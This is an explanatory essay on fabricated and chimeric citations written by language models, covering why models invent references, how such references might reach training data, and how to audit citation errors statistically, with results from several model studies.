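# Fabricated citations in machine-written text: how they spread through the web and back into training data

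## How a source that does not exist gets into a text

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. People produced such references long before computers did, by misremembering a title or copying a garbled entry from someone else's bibliography. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too, with authors, journal, volume and page numbers in the right places. Some of these references end up in journal articles, books, news stories and web pages, where later writers and other machines can copy them. Companies that build language models gather much of their training text from the same places. A fabricated reference may therefore pass from one model into the training text of the next, though how often this happens is much less certain than the fact that models invent references.

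Nearly everything in a fabricated reference can be true. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write short literature reviews on three mental disorders and cite at least twenty academic sources in each. One reference in the output credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351 to 378, and includes a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article.

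No such article exists. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, analysed the reference for the journal *Nature*, and most of its parts are real. The authors are psychologists who published *Implicit theories and youth mental health problems* (Schleider, Abel and Weisz, 2015) together, with their names in the same order. Schleider studies single-session interventions for teenagers, and some words in the invented title appear in titles the authors have published. The journal exists, and volume 18 is its volume for 2022. But Annual Reviews' *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022) lists nothing under that title. Page 351 falls inside an article on recurrent depression (pages 329 to 357), and page 378 falls inside the next article, on suicide among African American adolescents. The DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but does not resolve.

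In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) analyzed a similar fabricated marketing citation from GPT-4.1. Two of the surnames came from one real study, the opening words of the title from another, and the journal from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers matched nothing.

### How a language model writes a reference

A language model on its own has no catalogue of publications to consult. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which training has adjusted so that for any stretch of text the model yields a probability for each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. For a reference of *m* tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

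P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Nobody has traced the Schleider reference through GPT-4o, but the formula suggests how it was produced. In a text on mental health, Schleider's name is likely to be followed by the names of people she has published with. The journal and year largely determine the volume number. Nothing determines the page numbers, so the model guesses them in the right format. No step in the calculation checks whether the reference corresponds to a document.

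Niimi ties whether a model cites a work correctly to how often that work appears in the training text. A landmark paper appears in so many bibliographies, blog posts and discussions that the model can reproduce its entry almost word for word. The model retains only part of the entry for a paper with few citations, and it fills the gaps with pieces of neighbouring entries.

There is also a mathematical argument that a model fitted well to true text will still produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered an idealised corpus of *n* true documents, each with at most one arbitrary fact that no rule could predict. They took the model to be calibrated, which means roughly that the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in real text. They also assumed that facts absent from the corpus are, on average, equally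 likely to be true. Let *M* be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, *F* the number of true facts and *H* the number of possible false ones. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

rate of false statements ≥ M/n − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

For a large corpus and a kind of fact with many false alternatives, the last two terms are small, so M/n matters most. Good–Turing estimation uses the number of facts that appear only once to estimate how many the corpus missed altogether. A calibrated model has to assign a probability of about M/n to facts that are not in the corpus. Because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber the missing truths, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

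Kalai and Vempala point out that this argument does not fit references well. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Most references therefore occur more than once, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one other cause, because the model's parameters have to encode much more than article titles. If they are right, better training or looking references up could stop models from inventing them.

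In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than telling them from invalid ones. Their analysis covers any system fitted to the distribution of language, so they reject word-by-word writing as the root cause, although it can lead a model into a sentence that has no true ending. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible and all wrong.

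All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. In the next stage, post-training, developers tune the model to give useful answers, and they can teach it to abstain by saying that it does not know or cannot find a source. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes another way abstention can fail. The company's researchers found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, that produces a refusal by default. A familiar name switches it off, sometimes when the model has learned nothing else about the person, and the model then answers anyway. References that attribute an invented title to a known researcher seem to be a case of this, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism produced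 the Schleider reference.

Most current chatbots can also look up documents while they answer, which is called retrieval. In the safest design, the model never writes the reference itself. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this works in search tools for academic literature. The database gives each passage an identifier, and the model puts only that identifier after its sentence. An ordinary program confirms that the identifier belongs to a passage the search returned, then replaces it with the bibliographic details on file. This prevents the model from making up an author or a page number, but it can still misreport what the passage contains without failing any of the checks.

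This design depends on a closed, curated database. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on the open web, models still invent links even when they have real search results. A search can also seem to confirm a source that does not exist. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate a nonexistent paper, ChatGPT confirmed that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

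### Telling the failures apart

Writers on the subject use "hallucinated citation", "ghost reference" and "Frankenstein citation" for overlapping things. Narrower terms keep the evidence in order.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A reference to a work that does not exist, whoever or whatever produced it |
| Chimeric reference | A fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications |
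| Bibliographic error | A wrong detail (year, page, author, identifier) in a reference to a real work |
| Quotation error | A citation of a real source that does not support the statement it accompanies |
| Invented quotation | Words in quotation marks that the named person or document never produced |
| Invented expert | A person whom a text quotes by name as an authority, and who demonstrably does not exist or does not hold the stated post |
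| Untraceable source | A cited work or quoted person that a defined search fails to find; it may still be real |

The hardest distinction is between a chimeric reference and a bad bibliographic error. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, who works for a company that sells citation checks, gives an example from a published article. The reference has the right title, journal, volume and pages for a 2017 paper on fat cells grown from stem cells, but it names three authors who had no part in that paper and who once published together on something else. The correct details are enough to lead a reader to one real article, so bibliographic error is a better label for it than for the Schleider reference, which leads to no article.

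Not all researchers draw the line there. Linardon and colleagues accepted a reference as genuine only if a real publication closely matched both its title and its authors, while Niimi went mainly by the title. The fat-cell reference would probably count as fabricated under Linardon's rule and as partly wrong under Niimi's, so two studies could report different fabrication rates for identical output. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) grades references from "probable real" through "near miss" and "distant chimera" to outright fabrication. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) judges author, title, year, venue and DOI separately, so the reader can see which parts of a reference are wrong.

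A working DOI does not prove that the cited paper exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) has a separate category, "identifier hijacking", for valid identifiers attached to the details of nonexistent papers. Morley found a valid DOI in a reference to a nonexistent article on thyroid nodules, and an invalid DOI in a reference to a real dental trial.

Quotation error is a term from audits of medical journals, and it covers both paraphrase and direct quotation. The source is real and the reference may be accurate, but the citing text misrepresents what the source says. An invented quotation is made-up wording, which a news story might attribute to a real professor. If the professor is made up too, the story has an invented expert. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a paper in a pharmacy journal whose reference list credited Ivan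 Oransky, a founder of the site, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. This is a fabricated reference with a real author's name, rather than an invented quotation or an invented expert, because Oransky exists and the paper did not quote him as an expert.

An "untraceable" reference is one that a search failed to find. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the reference, then for the full list of authors, then for the title. If that failed, they repeated the process in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, and finally checked the relevant issue of the journal and the publisher's site. A shorter search can miss real works. Chen and colleagues note that a database may not have indexed a recent paper yet, and Naddaf and Quill left some references undecided because the articles had supposedly appeared in regional journals in other languages. Calling a reference fabricated requires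 positive evidence that it does not exist, such as a contents list that shows something else on the cited pages. For a person, the equivalent would be a denial from the university that supposedly employs them.

### How developers assemble a training corpus

A training corpus is the text from which a language model learns. Building one usually starts with crawling, in which programs visit web pages, save copies and follow links to other pages. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, and add other collections. Niimi notes that the corpus for Meta's LLaMA model also included scientific preprints and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

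Next, filtering software strips out menus and advertisements, then discards spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages that score badly on automatic measures of quality. Because these scores depend on how a page reads, they don't distinguish an article with one fabricated reference from any other article.

Developers also spend considerable effort removing duplicates, as Kalai and Vempala note. They usually target copies of the same document or of long passages, so forty different articles that cite the same nonexistent paper may all stay in the data.

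During training, the software splits the text into tokens, has the model predict each one from those before it, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It does this for false references as well as true ones.

### The route in four steps

A false source could get from one model to the next as follows:

1. A model invents the source.
2. Someone publishes a text that contains it.
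3. Other people or machines repeat it.
4. A developer trains a later model on the result.

Each step needs its own evidence. Invention is the easiest to establish, because a researcher can ask a model for references, save the output and check whether each source exists.

The origin of a fabricated reference is harder to trace in a published paper, because nothing in the reference shows how it was produced. Tay examined a nonexistent paper that had dozens of citations on Google Scholar, and found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Human error is the likelier source there, though Tay also warns that the citing papers were of such poor quality that their dates may be wrong. Occasionally an author can explain where a reference came from. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a distorted version of one of his preprints in the reference list of a paper in a dental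 journal, and a co-author of that paper told Naddaf and Quill that the entry came from a language model's suggestion.

Evidence that a false reference was copied has to rule out coincidence, because two people who put similar questions to similar models might receive the same chimeric reference independently. Some databases make copying easier by holding citation-only records, which are built from other papers' reference lists and have no document attached. A chatbot can also find a false reference on a web page and repeat it without any new training, so false references can circulate through web search even if they are not circulating through training data.

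Proving the last step would require showing that the false source was still in the corpus after filtering, and that the later model behaves differently because of it. Tay doubts that old human errors have had such an effect, because they make up far too small a fraction of the training text, but knows of no study that has tested this. If Niimi is right that frequency governs what a model can reproduce, the objection is weaker for a source repeated on hundreds of pages. Tay proposes checking whether known false references from before chatbots appear in model output more often than expected. The models would have to answer without web access, and even then a match could mean that the model had invented the same plausible reference independently.

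## Quotation audits in medicine and how to adapt them

The quotation audit, which medical researchers used long before chatbots existed, is the obvious starting point for measuring invented sources. Researchers sample statements that cite a source, obtain the source and judge whether it supports the statement. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) traces the practice to 1985, when De Lacey and colleagues checked 300 references in medical journals. Dozens of teams have since run such audits, mostly within a single specialty, because raters must understand both texts well enough to compare them.

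### How an audit works

The auditors choose journals and a period, then draw citations at random. Most teams draw entries from reference lists and look up where the article cites them, while De Lacey's team drew cited statements from the text. This difference in sampling accounts for much of the disagreement over how common errors are.

Next, the auditors obtain each source, and two raters independently compare it with the citing statement. An error is major if the source contradicts the statement, fails to support it or deals with something else. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives the example of a statement that human subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The source cited for it was an experiment in which rats poisoned when young still had failing kidneys after their lead levels had returned to normal.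 A minor error leaves the meaning intact, such as reporting 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Auditors differ in how they treat secondary citations, where an author cites a source such as a review article for a finding that the source took from somewhere else. Some teams count these as minor errors, and others record them separately or ignore them.

The auditors also report how often the two raters agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, because most quotations are correct and two careless raters would agree on most of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

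κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark 15 percent of quotations as wrong at random, they will agree on 74.5 percent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.61. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) includes seven studies that reported kappa. Their average was 0.73, which statisticians usually regard as good. One team that calculated kappa separately for minor errors got 0.26 (Jergas and Baethge), so the rates for major errors are more dependable.

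Two grades give little information about how a citation went wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer nine categories in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, including a changed number, a reversed finding, and a specific result that the citing author stretched into a general one. Their raters reached a kappa of 0.76 on a set of 15 citations and 0.63 on a set of 49. Both sets were small, and the errors were deliberate distortions of correct citations, so agreement on naturally occurring errors could be lower.

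### What the auditors found, and what they divided by

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of references had a quotation error and 11.9 percent had a major one. Rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7 to 83 percent. Liu and colleagues were still repeating the one-in-four figure in November 2026.

The error rate depends on whether errors are divided by references or by quotations. Most of the original teams counted wrong quotations but divided by the number of references they had sampled, even though an article often cites the same reference several times. Mogull shows the effect in an audit of orthopedic journals with 136 errors among the quotations of 200 references, or 68 errors per 100 references. The articles quoted those references 398 times, so 34 percent of the quotations were wrong. Across 15 studies, the same 804 errors come to 24.1 per 100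 references or 14.5 percent of quotations.

Ten of those 15 studies did not report how many quotations they covered. Mogull estimated the number by multiplying the number of references by 1.66, the average number of quotations per reference in four studies that gave both figures. This can make the error rate too low. In an ophthalmology audit, the researchers reported on the first quotation of each of 200 references and found 50 errors. If they judged only those 200 quotations, the error rate should be 25 percent, but Mogull's method gives 15 percent.

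Baethge and Jergas adopted the per-quotation denominator when they updated their review. From 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, they estimated a total error rate of 16.9 percent, with roughly half of the errors major. Recalculating their original 28 studies the same way lowered the rate from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. The drop from the first review therefore reflects the new denominator rather than more careful authors, and the error rate showed no trend over the four decades the studies cover. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 studies, which had an error rate of 12.7 percent, against 21.5 percent for the rest. They think this gap suggests that their overall figure is conservative, which fits the ophthalmology case.

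The definition of an error can affect the error rate as much as the denominator does. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, examined 250 random citations from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and found an error rate of 25 percent. According to Times Higher Education, about half of the errors (12.9 percent of all citations) were citations for statements that no outside source could support, such as a claim about a paper's own methods. Another 8.5 percent of citations did not support the statement, and 3.6 percent supported it only partially. Without the first group, the error rate would be about 12 percent.

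In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) replaced the raters with the cited authors, who are best placed to judge. They showed each of 2,648 authors a real citation of their own work, and the authors judged 16.6 percent of the citations to be wrong. The rate did not differ significantly between disciplines, and Wakeling and colleagues suspect that differences in method explain much of the variation among earlier audits.

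| Work | Evidence | Denominator | Total errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 studies | Mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 studies | Quotations, partly estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Smith and Cumberledge, 2020 | 250 citations | Citations | 25% | Different grades |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 studies | Quotations, partly estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% |
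| Wakeling and colleagues, 2025 | 2,648 authors | One citation per author | 16.6% | Different grades |

### What these rates can serve as a baseline for

Auditors can use an error rate of about one in six as a benchmark for quotation errors in machine-written medical articles, provided they count per quotation and apply the same definitions. The benchmark is loose, because Baethge and Jergas give a 95 percent prediction interval of 5 to 46 percent, the range in which they would expect the true rate in another such study to fall. An audit that finds errors in 25 percent of a chatbot's quotations therefore does not show that the chatbot quotes worse than people do. To compare the two, the same raters would have to grade human and machine texts on the same subjects without knowing which were which.

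The quotations behind the human figures date from 1984 to 2022, and Baethge and Jergas think their estimate may be "among the last largely unafflicted by AI".

The medical audits provide no baseline rate for fabricated references. Jergas and Baethge removed a reference from the denominator when its errors were so bad that nobody could track down the source. This was sensible for their purpose, because a rater cannot compare a statement with a missing document, but it excluded works that might never have existed. Some authors cited nonexistent works even before chatbots. F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* whom Mogull quotes, warned that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary", but he gave no rate. The audits also provide no rate for invented experts, because they checked cited works and not whether the people quoted in an article were real.

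A fabrication rate of 2 percent and a quotation-error rate of 17 percent measure different failures, and a text can have both, so comparing them doesn't show that machines are more careful than human writers. To get a human baseline for fabrication, researchers have to run the same search for missing sources on articles from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Adapting the audit to machine-written articles

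An audit of machine-written news stories, reports or web pages has to check that a source exists before checking whether it supports the text. "Invented source" below covers fabricated references and invented experts.

**Sampling frame.** The frame is the list from which the auditor draws a sample. Medical auditors could use the contents of journals, but nobody has a list of all machine-written articles. A frame built from articles that became notorious for fake sources would guarantee a high rate of fabricated citations. Jergas and Baethge excluded a similar kind of study from their main analysis, those that examined how authors had cited one particular paper, because researchers may have chosen the paper after noticing that people misquoted it. Software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text is also a poor way to build the frame, because its mistakes carry over into the sample.

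An auditor can instead sample articles known to be machine-written, either because the publisher labels them or because the auditor generated them. The auditor can also sample from everything an outlet published in a given period, whoever wrote it, but the result then describes that outlet and not language models in general. Error rates can differ even between outlets in the same field. Mogull compares two audits of orthopedic journals that found error rates of 34 and 18 percent, although their results for the two journals they both covered were close.

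The auditor should save each page on the day of the draw, in case the publisher later edits it, and should extract the sources carefully. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) first extracted reference lists from PDF files with a program that joined identifiers to the text after them and extracted parts of tables as references. When İlter used the same papers' source files instead and checked doubtful entries by hand, the apparent fabrication rate fell from 17.0 percent to 0.14 percent.

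When an audit checks whether sources exist, the natural unit is one distinct source in one article. If a story quotes the same professor four times, there is still only one source to verify, and counting her four times would repeat the denominator problem of the medical audits. For checking whether sources support the claims attributed to them, the unit should be the individual statement, because a real source may support one claim and contradict the next. The share of articles with at least one invented source is also worth reporting, because people read whole articles. But that share rises with the number of sources per article, so it is a poor basis for comparing outlets.

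**Searching for works.** The auditor chooses the databases, search order and query wording in advance, so that suspicious-looking references get the same search as the rest. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, pairs of librarians independently searched PubMed, Google, Google Scholar and journal websites for each reference. These sources are a good core for medical subjects, but other fields need library catalogues and local-language indexes. İlter, for example, found 19 real works that were missing from the indexes his program had queried.

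A search result counts only if it leads to the document or to the publisher's own record of it. This excludes citation-only records, such as those in Google Scholar that an article in Information Matters describes.

Medical auditors never had to search for people, so the procedure has to be built from scratch. A workable version starts with the person's name, post, employer and field as given in the article. The auditor checks the employer's staff directory, including archived copies from around the date of the article, then professional registers, publication databases and news archives. Pages that only repeat the article do not count. If the search finds nothing, the auditor writes to the employer and the outlet, with a fixed deadline and one reminder.

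The auditor has to match the post or field as well as the name, because a fictitious Dr. Sarah Chen will have many real namesakes. People also retire and change jobs, so the auditor checks whether the person held the post when the article appeared. If the person is real, the auditor also asks her whether the quotation is genuine, and records an invented quotation separately from an invented expert.

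**Outcomes.** Each source gets exactly one outcome for existence.

| Outcome | Evidence required | Counts as invented? |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | The document, the publisher's record, or independent confirmation of the person and post | No |
| Exists, with wrong details | The details still lead to one identifiable work or person | No |
| Shown to be invented | Positive evidence, such as a journal issue with other articles on the cited pages, or an employer's denial | Yes |
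| Untraceable | Nothing found after the full search | No; the auditor reports it separately |
| Could not be checked | A database was down, the employer did not reply, or the article gave too few details | Never |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A source is untraceable if the auditor completed the search without finding it, and it could not be checked if the auditor did not complete the search. Researchers often put all the failures in one category. For example, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* searched for 298 references in PubMed and Google Scholar and classed every untraceable one as hallucinated.

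Sources that could not be checked are excluded from the main denominator, but the auditor should report how many there were and recalculate the rate as if all of them were invented. If this changes the main finding, the audit is inconclusive.

In the second stage, two raters grade only the sources that exist, judging how well each supports the claim, as in a medical audit. Results can be much worse at this stage than in the check for existence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes such a two-stage audit of citations that language models wrote in answers to biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real records, 37 percent fully supported the claim. The share that pointed to the wrong paper was 15.9 percent with one language model as judge and 10.6 percent with another. This disagreement is a good reason to keep human raters for at least part of the sample.

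### From counts to rates

A sample gives only an estimate, and invented sources may be rare. The familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, behaves badly in that situation. If an auditor finds no invented source among 300, it runs from zero to zero, as though the auditor had proved that none exist. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p* among *n* sources it is

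( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For zero out of 300, it runs from zero to 1.3 percent.

The formula treats every source as an independent draw. Sources in the same article are not independent, because a writer who lets a chatbot invent one reference will probably let it invent others. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. With *m* sources per article and an intra-article correlation ρ,

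design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The correlation is 0 if two sources from one article are no more alike than two from different articles, and 1 if each article's sources are either all real or all invented. Replacing *n* with the effective sample size in the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval for clustered data. İlter's published interval is too narrow because it treats all the references as independent, even though two of the 50 papers that İlter checked contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references.

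When articles differ widely in their number of sources, a bootstrap is safer. The auditor draws whole articles from the sample at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate. After repeating this thousands of times, the auditor takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval. If the same invented expert appears in many articles, those articles are not independent, and the auditor should resample whole outlets instead.

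A further correction is for mistakes in the check itself. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of invented sources that the check flags, and specificity (*Sp*) the share of real ones that it passes. If the true rate of invention is π, the check will flag a share

f = Se·π + (1 − Sp)·(1 − π)

The first term contains the invented sources it catches and the second the real ones it flags by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, solving for π gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

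π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The auditor estimates *Se* and *Sp* by running the check on sources whose status is already known. Those sources must resemble the ones in the audit, because a search that passes 99 percent of famous journal articles may pass far fewer municipal reports.

The denominator shrinks as the check gets worse, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. The numerator turns negative when the check flags fewer sources than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers set negative estimates to zero. They also combined the correction with a bootstrap over papers and redrew the sensitivity and specificity in every round, so the final interval included the uncertainty in both rates and in the sample of papers.

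When fabricated citations are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly all the sources are real and a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many false flags. Calibration should therefore use mostly sources known to be real.

An editor looking at a single flagged source needs a different number, the positive predictive value, or the share of flagged sources that are in fact invented:

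PPV = Se·π / ( Se·π + (1 − Sp)·(1 − π) )

The positive predictive value of a check, also called its precision, depends on the quality of the check and on π, the share of references that are fabricated. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a precision of 91 percent for one automated check. The same check would have lower precision on a collection with a smaller share of fabricated references.

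### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are made up. An auditor samples 300 machine-written articles with 5 named sources each, or 1,500 sources in total. The fixed search fails to find 60 of them. Further manual checking shows that 30 of the 60 are invented, and the other 30 remain untraceable. The intra-article correlation is 0.3.

The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,500 sources carry about as much information as 682 independent ones.

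| | Count | Rate | 95% interval, ignoring clustering | 95% interval, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not found by the search | 60 | 4.0% | 3.1–5.1% | 2.8–5.7% |
| Shown to be invented | 30 | 2.0% | 1.4–2.8% | 1.2–3.4% |

The auditor can report that at least 2.0 percent of the sources in the sample are invented. Calling all 60 fabricated would double the figure without evidence. The easiest way to narrow the interval is to sample more articles rather than more sources from each. Taking 10 sources from each of 150 articles would still give 1,500 sources, but the effective sample would fall to about 405.

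Suppose the auditor also tried the search on 200 sources known to be real, of which it found 196, and on 50 known to be invented, of which it flagged 45. Specificity is then 0.98 and sensitivity 0.90, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

π = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88 ≈ 2.3 percent

This corresponds to about 34 invented sources, of which the search flagged 31 and missed 3. This estimate is close to the 30 that the auditor confirmed by hand and suggests that most of the remaining untraceable sources are real.

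The agreement is partly luck, because the specificity estimate rests on only 200 real sources and its Wilson interval runs from 95.0 to 99.2 percent. At the lower end the corrected rate is zero, and at the upper end it is 3.6 percent. Only following up the flagged sources by hand rules out zero, so an auditor with limited time should spend it on that.

At least half of the flagged sources in this sample are invented, so the search has a positive predictive value of 50 percent or more. In a collection where one source in a thousand is invented, that value would drop to about 4 percent, and the same search would flag about 22 real sources for every invented one.

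## Experiments that ask models for references

In an elicitation study, researchers ask a language model for references and check each one. They can vary the model, the topic or the wording of the request while holding the rest constant.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) set the pattern for later work. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge, with at least five scholarly sources in each. They then searched for all 636 references and counted a reference as real if an existing work nearly matched its title and authors. By that test, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Among the references to real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had a substantive bibliographic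 error. Later papers still quote these figures, though both models are long obsolete.

Linardon and colleagues used the same matching rule and a similar prompt on GPT-4o in June 2025, but varied how well known the subject was. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 references. The rate was 6 percent for major depression, 28 percent for binge eating disorder and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder, which have been studied far less. Narrowing the request to digital treatments raised the rate for binge eating disorder from 17 to 46 percent, but lowered it for body dysmorphic disorder from 32 to 24 percent. Thirty-three of the fabricated references included a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles.

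The statistical tests in that study treat the 176 references as independent, although they come from only six texts. With about 29 references per text, even a correlation of 0.1 within texts gives a design effect of 3.8, which reduces the effective sample to 46 references. The effect of familiarity is plausible and agrees with other work, but six texts are too few to estimate its size.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. The finding is tentative because the study averaged only nine documents per system.

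Asking for a long list may have a similar effect. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which covers cardiology, no tool fabricated a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, all after the eleventh place and nine on one emerging topic. A model may invent references to complete the list when it runs out of real ones it can reproduce. But *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, found no consistent effect from the number of references requested.

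### Naser's audit of ten models

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models made by six companies. The prompts covered 101 topics in four fields, and each model answered each prompt three times. Naser asked for the most influential papers on a topic in some prompts and for advances since 2020 in others. Both kinds of prompt included instructions to list at least eight papers and to cite only those the model was confident existed.

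A program compared each reference with three bibliographic databases and scored it from 0 to 100. Title similarity made up 60 percent of the score, and authors and year made up 20 percent each. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was 26.6 percent in artificial intelligence and language processing and 50.1 percent in structural engineering. Every model did worse on recent work than on seminal work, with overall rates of 74.1 and 55.0 percent respectively.

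These figures probably overstate how often the models fabricated references. Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3 percent scored between 65 and 79, a band that the paper labels "probable real". Another model searched the web for 75 references from this band and classified 71 as genuine. Most references in the band therefore probably cite real works but contain bibliographic errors. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall hallucination rate from 41.7 to 17.4 percent and changes how the models rank.

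| Model | Counted as hallucinated, threshold 80 | Counted as hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
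| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Even the lower figures combine two kinds of failure. A reference that scores 60 could be either a badly garbled citation of one real paper or a chimeric reference like the Schleider example.

The rates for recent and seminal work also do not fit the model table. If those two kinds of prompt had produced all the references, the overall rate would be between 55.0 and 74.1 percent, but it is 41.7 percent. The likely cause is a third kind of prompt, which gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to choose five. The table's totals add up to all 69,557 references, so they seem to include these choices, which a model could hardly get wrong. If so, the table understates how often the models fail when they write references from memory, while the strict threshold overstates how many of the failures are fabrications. Readers cannot correct both errors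 from the published figures.

Naser also ran a control in which the models explained the same topics but were told not to cite papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference, and Naser concludes that the request to cite induces fabrication. However, the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, and a proper control prompt would not have mentioned citations.

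Most of the ten models in Naser's audit were small, and none used retrieval. Naser left out the largest systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so the audit is little evidence of how accurate the references would be for a researcher who uses a leading model with web search.

### Frontier models with search

Search has cut fabrication to a few percent or less in several tests of strong models, but many citations still do not support the text they accompany. In the clearest comparison, *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without search. They asked research questions based on the abstracts of real papers, with two follow-up questions in each conversation, and required citations for factual claims. An automated judge then looked up the cited sources, in full text where it could, and graded the reference and the content separately.

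| Model | Reference failures, no search | Reference failures, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Reference failures include wrong details as well as nonexistent works, so the rate of outright fabrication with search is probably below 6 or 7 percent. The rate of content failures is far above the rate of about one in six that auditors find in medical journals, but Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and used a different standard, so the two rates are not comparable. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97 percent of references and 88 percent of content decisions, in a check of only slightly more than 120 claims. Some content failures occurred because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and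 many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

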